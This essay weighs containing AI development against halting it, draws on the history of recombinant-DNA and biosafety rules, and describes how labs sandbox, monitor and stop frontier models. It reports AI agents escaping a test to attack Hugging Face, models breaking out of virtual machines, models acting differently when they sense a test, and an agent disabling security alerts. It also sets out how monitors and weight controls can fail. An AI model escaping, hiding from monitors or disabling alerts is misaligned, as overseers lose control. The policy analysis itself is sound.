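# Continuing AI Development Under Costly Containment Instead of Halting It

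## The proposal and its alternatives

Continuing artificial intelligence (AI) development under containment is one of three broad policies for dealing with the dangers of advanced AI. Its advocates want companies to keep building more capable AI systems, but under technical and legal restrictions strict enough to prevent a catastrophe. They accept that these restrictions will delay much of the benefit and prevent some of it entirely. Under the second policy, unrestricted development, companies must follow ordinary law but face no special limit on how fast they build or how capable their systems become. Under the third, a halt, all developers stop building more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

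The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's AI division all argue for a version of containment. All three companies would lose a great deal of business under a halt. That is a reason to want evidence beyond their word that they can build AI safely, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one in late 2026.

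Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. If a programmer tells a system to make software pass its tests, an aligned system repairs the software, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests.

Containment limits what a system can do and who can use it, whatever the system is inclined to do. A simple example is running a model on computers with no internet connection. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, puts containment before alignment. He argued in a post, which NDTV Profit covered in *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". In a later interview, which the Italian site TecnoAndroid summarised in *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, he said containment involves reducing a system's autonomy, choosing which tools it may use and keeping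 it inside its intended environment. A containment regime is the whole set of such restrictions, institutional as well as technical.

A worst-case outcome is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could in principle repair the damage, at enormous expense, so despite its size it would not be a worst case in this sense.

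The opportunity cost of a restriction is the value of what people give up because of it, such as treatments, income or a lead over a competitor. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

People use the words for slowing AI development loosely, which causes much confusion. A pause is a temporary stop by one developer, or of one training run or release. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. A halt is a stop that binds all developers. In 2025, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had endorsed a demand to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Pacing means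 deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, for instance by making developers wait some weeks before using a newly trained model to help build the next one.

### What the restrictions act on

Containing a system means limiting what it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains frontier models in sandboxes (closed computing environments with few privileges), on virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and behind barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

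Containing a system's spread means limiting who can access the system and protecting it from theft. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers after American officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

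Slowing a system's successors means limiting how quickly developers can move from one model to a stronger one. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei has suggested limiting the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI inside companies to improve AI.

A regime can do well on one of these and fail on another. A perfectly sandboxed model that no outsider has ever accessed can still write code for its successor. Fist and Khan, two policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, observe that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. Rules that apply only at release do not cover that period.

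### From the 2023 letter to "pacing the frontier"

In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Companies meanwhile wrote their own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for models that could open new ones. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase in his essay of 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel,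 and OpenAI also called for limits that day.

The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow development deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the text.

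In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits this support to the letter's drafting, which let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of pacing, but not that they would use it today. The signatories were not a majority at any company. In an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, though senior people signed at a much higher rate.

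The urgency comes mainly from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to a company figure repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step.

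OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But Amodei had by then changed his mind about speed, citing the acceleration since the summer and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test.

### Amodei's statement of the position

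In the September essay Amodei was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside it with access close to an employee's.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
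- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he believes that pacing development to give researchers an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

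In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Instead of a halt, he proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By "pausing" he evidently means stopping AI development in general, since he reports in the same essay that Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

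Amodei's reasons support calling a halt "undesirable" better than calling it "infeasible". The danger that an authoritarian state develops powerful AI first counts against an American stop that China ignores, but not against one that China joins. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to say outright whether he would want an indefinite stop that included every relevant party, and complains that he never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it could not. Judging by the essay alone, the complaint is fair, because Amodei describes good practices at length without establishing that they are sufficient.

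OpenAI's version, set out in *People must remain in control of the future*, has a different emphasis. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they want to limit how far AI may exceed people in intelligence. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman conceded that this is a high-level idea and that the details will matter a lot.

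### The argument and its opponents

Stripped of the differences between its advocates, the case for containment runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI can bring very large benefits, so delaying it has a real opportunity cost.
2. Unrestricted development carries a serious probability of a worst-case outcome, which nobody could undo.
3. Restrictions on AI systems, on access to them and on the pace of their development can make that probability low enough.
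4. A halt is infeasible, or it would cost more than it is worth.
5. Therefore development should continue under such restrictions, and society should accept their opportunity cost.

What counts as "low enough" depends on which half of premise 4 is true. If a halt is impossible, containment only has to be better than unrestricted development, and even leaky restrictions might be. If a halt is possible but has major drawbacks, containment also has to be better than the halt, and leaky restrictions may not be. Describing a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" therefore leaves unclear which standard containment must meet.

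Those who favour unrestricted development mostly deny premise 2, the serious probability of irreversible catastrophe. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a commentary in the conservative outlet The Blaze, grants that AI poses real risks but points to 2019, when OpenAI, with Amodei as research director, withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 as too dangerous. GPT-2 now looks primitive and did no great harm. The example is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI's fears then concerned fake news, impersonation and spam, and a false alarm about those is little evidence about a model that can break into well-protected computers. Still, the commentary's demand for evidence before each new restriction is reasonable, and advocates of containment should answer it.

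Others on this side object to the conclusion because they think the argument leaves out a drawback. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that large companies can afford heavy regulation that new ones cannot, so pacing would protect Anthropic from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, adds that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would be in control. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject a particular regime on these grounds. Wiblin notes that President Trump opposes both pacing and any binding regulation of AI, but also cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

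Fist and Khan hold an intermediate view. They take both the benefits and the dangers seriously, are unsure how soon AI research will be automated, and want the government to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. In effect, they accept premise 1, find premise 2 plausible enough to act on, and leave the choice between containment and a halt for later.

Advocates of a halt accept premise 2 and deny premises 3 and 4. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which presupposes that governments can enforce it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks human security measures will be futile once recursive self-improvement starts in earnest. If he is right, premise 3 fails during recursive self-improvement,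 when it matters most.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, another research group, make a different argument against premise 3 in an essay that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes. They argue that approving models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine how dangerous a given model may become. Companies would then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection would apply even if superintelligence could be contained in principle, because it depends only on the people who set the restrictions being unable to tell which ones each model needs.

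## The precedent in biology: a moratorium replaced by containment levels

Molecular biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they had to set rules for work whose dangers nobody could measure. They had just learned to cut DNA from different organisms, join the pieces in a test tube and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a living cell that would copy it, usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. If an altered strain escaped from a laboratory, it might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses.

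### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the possible hazards of recombinant DNA, and the academy formed a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists were to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

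The moratorium was a small-scale halt. It applied to every laboratory and came with conditions for ending it, but it covered only two lines of work and nobody enforced it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to lift the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. They still knew very little about the hazards, and the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives this as their reason for caution. Yet they agreed that most of the work should go ahead, because they expected suitable barriers to contain the organisms. Part of their confidence came from bacteria, still being developed, that would barely be able to multiply outside a laboratory. They thought these bacteria could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

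The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) noted that the Asilomar conference's recommendations would have allowed research under looser conditions. But the guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

### Matching containment to risk

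The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. The first, physical containment, had four levels, P1 to P4. The NIH official Bernard Talbot likens P1 to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed only inward, and in P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

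Biological containment relied on organisms that would do badly if they got out. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes three levels for *E. coli*:

- EK1 was the common laboratory strain K12, which does not normally settle in the human bowel, together with carrier DNA that rarely moves to other bacteria.
- EK2 was a version that scientists had weakened further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients scarce in nature. Laboratory tests had to show that the inserted DNA would survive outside special conditions no more than about once in 100 million.
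- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

Each permitted experiment then received a level for each kind of containment. The table gives examples for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists inserted unsorted fragments of an organism's entire DNA.

| Source of the inserted DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
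| Plants with no known pathogen or toxin | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make no toxin | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it might contain genes or hidden viruses that would work in people. A laboratory could trade physical containment against biological containment, or lower the required containment by one step by purifying a fragment to 99% and showing that it contained no harmful genes. Primate experiments therefore had two routes to approval on paper, but Singer reports that nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so only the few P4 laboratories could do them. The rule amounted to a ban for any laboratory that did not yet have the required containment.

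NIH also banned some experiments. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from tumour viruses of moderate risk, insert genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or make plant pathogens more virulent or able to infect more species. They could not give microbes drug resistance that might compromise treatment, or release any recombinant organism into the environment. They needed an exception from the advisory committee to grow more than 10 litres of culture containing recombinant DNA known to make harmful products.

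According to Singer, one could argue that P4 laboratories and weakened organisms together would essentially contain even these recombinants, but NIH prohibited the experiments because a containment failure could do so much damage that scientists should defer the work anyway. NIH thus considered the size of the worst outcome as well as its probability. British guidelines of the same year prohibited no experiments.

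### How the rules loosened

NIH deliberately set containment high at first and promised to lower it only on substantial evidence. Some of that evidence came quickly, at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts agreed that K12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978, after public comment and a hearing, NIH lowered the required containment for experiments in general and exempted the least hazardous classes. It then amended the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and allowed others to start without prior approval. NIH also let companies that volunteered for review exceed the 10-litre limit to make human insulin and growth hormone.

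Companies could follow the NIH guidelines only voluntarily, because no national law made them binding on industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor. Some local governments intervened. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board's members, who included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, began with no knowledge of recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

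By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without any demonstrated hazard, and Talbot concluded that they had initially overestimated the dangers. Talbot's employer funded much of this research, but the Falmouth consensus supports the same conclusion.

This clean record is weak evidence that containment works. If E. coli K12 carrying foreign DNA was harmless all along, laboratories would have had much the same record with leaky barriers. Laboratories that hold organisms known to be dangerous are a better test.

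### When laboratories leak

Such laboratories now use a similar scale, biosafety levels 1 to 4 (BSL-1 to BSL-4). Work with the SARS coronavirus tested the upper levels soon after the first epidemic ended in mid-2003. In late August, a researcher in Singapore who had been studying a different virus, West Nile, fell ill with SARS. Investigators blamed accidental contamination in a laboratory and found no further spread, according to WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003).

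*Laboratory-acquired SARS raises worries on biosafety* (Orellana, 2004) reports that a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in December 2003 after testing herbal remedies against coronavirus. He then flew to a conference in Singapore and felt unwell only on the day he returned, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. A later review, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, lists the Taiwanese laboratory as BSL-4, the highest level, and the Singapore laboratory as BSL-3.

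The Beijing escape of spring 2004 was worse, because the virus spread beyond the laboratory's staff. Two workers at the National Institute of Virology developed SARS. *SARS under control, but lab-safety questions remain* (Watts, 2004) reports that eight people caught the disease, one woman died and the authorities quarantined hundreds. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reported that the institute had recently experimented on live SARS virus, but that neither worker was known to have handled it. The outbreak ended without a settled explanation of how the two workers became infected.

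Containment can fail because of faulty buildings as well as human error. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, England, where a government institute and a vaccine maker both worked with it, and infected cattle on nearby farms. British investigators thought the virus had probably got out through leaking drains.

It is hard to say how often pathogens escape or infect laboratory workers. American laboratories sent 639 reports of possible releases to the Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved infected workers, none of whom died or passed the disease on. Some 10,600 people had approved access to the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins in 2010. If that number was typical of the period, about one worker in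 7,000 caught an infection each year. In Canada, where reporting is mandatory, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counted 40 exposures in a year, or 3.8 for every 100 licences, with two suspected infections. Worldwide, a study cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* found 309 infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, and traced 69.3% to procedural errors by staff.

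These counts are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that no list of such events is complete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on laboratories reporting their own incidents. To close part of this gap in the United States, NIH proposes in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards. According to a summary by NIH (2026), the draft would require institutions to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures.

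High containment therefore makes escapes rare for any one worker, but not across thousands of laboratories over decades. Society can tolerate that rate when an escape infects one technician, or when health officials can trace and isolate the contacts, as they did in Beijing. The same rate is harder to accept for a virus that could start a pandemic.

### The gain-of-function dispute

That worry led the US government in October 2014 to stop new funding for certain gain-of-function research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals, replacing a halt with conditional permission as Asilomar had done.

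This time the rules became tighter. A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if significant harm to society could follow (United States Government, 2026). Proposals that could have such a result go to an independent review body. Applicants must show how they will change the experiment to keep it out of the prohibited category, and better laboratory safeguards do not make prohibited research eligible for funding.

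Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology objected to the ban in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He said the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. This is an argument for containment over a halt. If the society is right, the ban will leave the United States less able to respond to outbreaks.

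The new policy also shares a weakness with the 1976 guidelines, because both bind researchers through federal funding. The US government acknowledges that only further legislation could stop all such research by American organisations.

### How far the analogy carries

Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 framework loosely on biosafety levels, and other companies likewise tie stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. These frameworks place the burden of proof differently from NIH, which started with strict containment and relaxed it as evidence of safety came in. The AI frameworks add their strictest safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, or when its developer can no longer rule that out. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, the model stays under the looser rules.

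Microbes also do not plan. *E. coli* K12 does poorly outside the laboratory whether or not anyone is testing it, and it does not look for gaps in the barriers. OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Most laboratory escapes came from human error, and an AI system that can find and exploit such errors can escape much more easily than a virus, which gets out only when an error happens to release it. AI may therefore get through barriers that work well against microbes.

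The method of weakening the organism is also harder to apply to AI, because the abilities that make a system dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. Biologists lost little of what they wanted from a weakened bacterium, since it still copied the inserted gene.

Early recombinant DNA research was also mostly academic, and researchers depended on grants that NIH could withhold. AI companies raise their own money and are in what Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* calls a gold rush, so voluntary restraint is less likely to last.

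Those who oppose special restrictions on AI can cite the overestimated dangers of recombinant DNA, as they cite OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. But biologists learned that K12 was harmless by studying it while the restrictions were in force, and nobody could have relied on that result in 1974. Supporters of containment can point out that the false alarm did fairly little harm. The moratorium lasted about seven months and the strictest guidelines two and a half years, and bacteria were making human insulin soon afterwards. This is their best argument from the case, but it depends on regulators being able to get evidence of safety that quickly, which Westover and Sheffield argue they cannot do for AI.

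Supporters of a halt can point to the forbidden experiments. Neither the scientists at Asilomar nor NIH thought containment was enough for every experiment, and the American government has now ruled out a further class of research at any safety level. These prohibitions let the rest of biology continue, so they are a better precedent for a permanent ban on superintelligence alone, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, than for stopping all work on more capable AI.

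## How AI systems are contained during training, testing and release

AI companies tend to restrict a model most tightly during training and loosen the restrictions as more people use it. OpenAI described its version of this approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by employees) and external deployment (release to customers). Because OpenAI is describing its own practice, the account is better evidence of what the company intends than of how well the measures work.

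日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists four layers of protection:

- Alignment training makes the model more likely to behave as its developers intend.
- Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards assess users' requests and the model's actions, and stop the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring detects unusual behaviour so that staff can investigate and intervene.

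If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for separate reasons. If two layers each miss one dangerous act in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But a model skilled enough to get out of a closed environment may also be skilled enough to hide from a monitor, in which case the second layer adds much less protection.

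OpenAI relies on different layers of containment at each stage. The classifiers in the table are programs that label requests or actions as acceptable or dangerous.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed computers with no internet connection | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
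| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

A model moves to the next stage only if it and its safeguards both pass a safety review.

### Training and testing on closed computers

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warned that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. OpenAI gives three reasons for containing models most strictly during research. The models have not finished safety training or passed pre-release reviews. Researchers sometimes run them at a far larger scale than customers would. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the motion of fluids. Models in training also take huge numbers of actions that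 no person checks one by one. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

Isolation is also less of a burden at this stage than it would be later, because the model has no customers. But a model without internet access cannot practise on live websites or online services, so developers have to build offline substitutes. This limitation matters little for a model learning mathematics, but much more for one that will do office work on other people's systems.

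OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolation alone cannot contain a highly capable model, so it also monitors frontier models throughout research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as it generates text and passes anything unusual to automated investigators, which check for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards. Serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which researchers could otherwise use for their own work.

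OpenAI uses a central service called Control Room to stop research jobs quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the computers running a model check with this service whether a job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the computers treat this as a refusal, and research models produce no output. A fault in this one service could therefore interrupt a large part of OpenAI's research, but the company accepts that risk so that no model runs without a working way to stop it.

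Companies also test models in isolation, because the surest way to learn whether a model can break into computers is to have it attempt a break-in. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the barriers around its training systems. The results included escapes from virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Isolation makes some tests less informative, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models are getting better at noticing simulated data and staged obstacles, and that a model may then behave as it thinks the tester wants. This can make a model look worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful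 for comparing models, but less so for estimating how often a model will misbehave in real use.

### Use by employees

Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for ordinary work outside the isolated environment. The company treats this as a major change in risk, because the model can now act directly on the systems OpenAI uses to develop and run its products.

Isolation has to be relaxed at this point, because an assistant cannot repair source code it cannot open. But once a model has legitimate access to the code, a barrier cannot block harmful changes while allowing helpful ones. Alignment matters more from here on, because much depends on whether the model is inclined to make the right change. OpenAI gives the example of an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched off the alerts, which a barrier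 around the company's network would not have prevented.

OpenAI tests a model's alignment before letting it out of isolation. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security limits. Others replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model tends to behave. The company also checks how easily people can detect the model's misbehaviour. A model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that gives no sign of it.

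The remaining restrictions inconvenience employees and limit their freedom to some extent. OpenAI applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to employees as to the public, so an employee's legitimate request may also be blocked. A review program sends risky-looking actions back to the programmer, which slows the work. Monitors mainly check for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

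日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI carries out more alignment and safety evaluations before public release than before internal use. A model therefore gains access to the company's code on less evidence than OpenAI requires for public release. That is reasonable if the main danger is misuse, because employees are fewer and easier to supervise than the public. If the main danger is recursive self-improvement, more of the evaluation should come before internal use, because internal use puts the model where people build its successors.

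### Release to some users, or with some abilities withheld

A company can release a dangerous model to selected organisations before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group. The benefit is clearest in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws can repair them before attackers have a similar tool. This head start lasts only until somebody else builds or steals a comparable model.

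Everyone outside the group loses the benefit. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need protection as much as a large technology company, but is less likely to get on the list. Selection also gives the developer power over who can defend themselves well.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, but the general version refuses advanced cyber requests. Vetted security specialists get stronger abilities through a programme called Daybreak, and a similar one, Rosalind, serves the life sciences. Classifiers alone handle cyber requests badly because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same flaw in nearly the same words, so a strict classifier blocks legitimate work while a lax one helps criminals. Vetting lets OpenAI be strict with the public without blocking the specialists it has approved, though it still refuses honest specialists who have not been vetted.

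Restricting release does not prevent a model like Astra from causing harm before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during the development of any model at the Critical threshold, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Astra met this threshold for cybersecurity. At the High threshold, the framework requires such safeguards only before deployment.

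General release exposes a model to many more tasks and to people who want to use it for harm. Before release, OpenAI runs automated attacks on its models and has outsiders test the most capable ones. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for users preparing cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps against someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces. This monitoring works best against slow preparations, because an investigation may come too late to stop a single quick attack. Customers also give up some privacy, because the company has to examine how they use the model.

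OpenAI can no longer isolate the model at this stage because it does not control what customers connect the model to. It relies on alignment instead, but admits in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every situation the model may encounter.

### Protecting the weights

All these restrictions depend on the developer still having the only copies of the model. In *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023), OpenAI listed among its open questions how malicious actors might use stolen frontier model weights.

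Someone who stole a model's weights could run it with hardly any of its restrictions. Control Room can block output only on computers that consult it. The classifiers and monitors are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Alignment training shapes the weights, but a thief with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copies and may not know how many exist. Theft therefore ends containment, while most other failures only weaken it. Containment would also end if a model sent its own weights to an outside computer.

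Developers protect weights by limiting who and what can read them and by watching for unusual transfers of data. Keeping training computers off the internet also leaves a thief fewer ways to get the files out. But none of this prevents distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without touching its weights. OpenAI looks for customers who do this without permission. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which OpenAI published, warned that it is difficult to stop a model's capabilities from spreading.

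Keeping a model's weights secret has drawbacks. Independent scientists cannot examine the model's internals, and a hospital that wants to keep patients' records private cannot run the model on its own computers. A developer that wants to contain a model also cannot publish its weights, because publication removes the same controls as theft does.

Suleyman used to be less worried about this. In 2023 he argued that people could keep control even of a model whose weights were public, because AI depends on chips and cables and the internet is "quite a well-policed environment", as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reported. Hardware would indeed limit a criminal gang, which would still need a great many specialised chips to use a very large stolen model widely. But the argument is much weaker against a government that has its own data centres and controls its own police, and Wiblin's concern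 about stolen weights is about such a government. Only 19% of 213 AI experts surveyed for Axios at the time were confident that humans would stay in control of AI.

### Limiting what a system is for

Developers can also contain AI by not building the kind of system that would be hardest to contain. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes extremely capable systems that each work on particular problems, such as medicine or clean energy, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He contrasts them with a single system that could outdo people at everything and keep improving itself.

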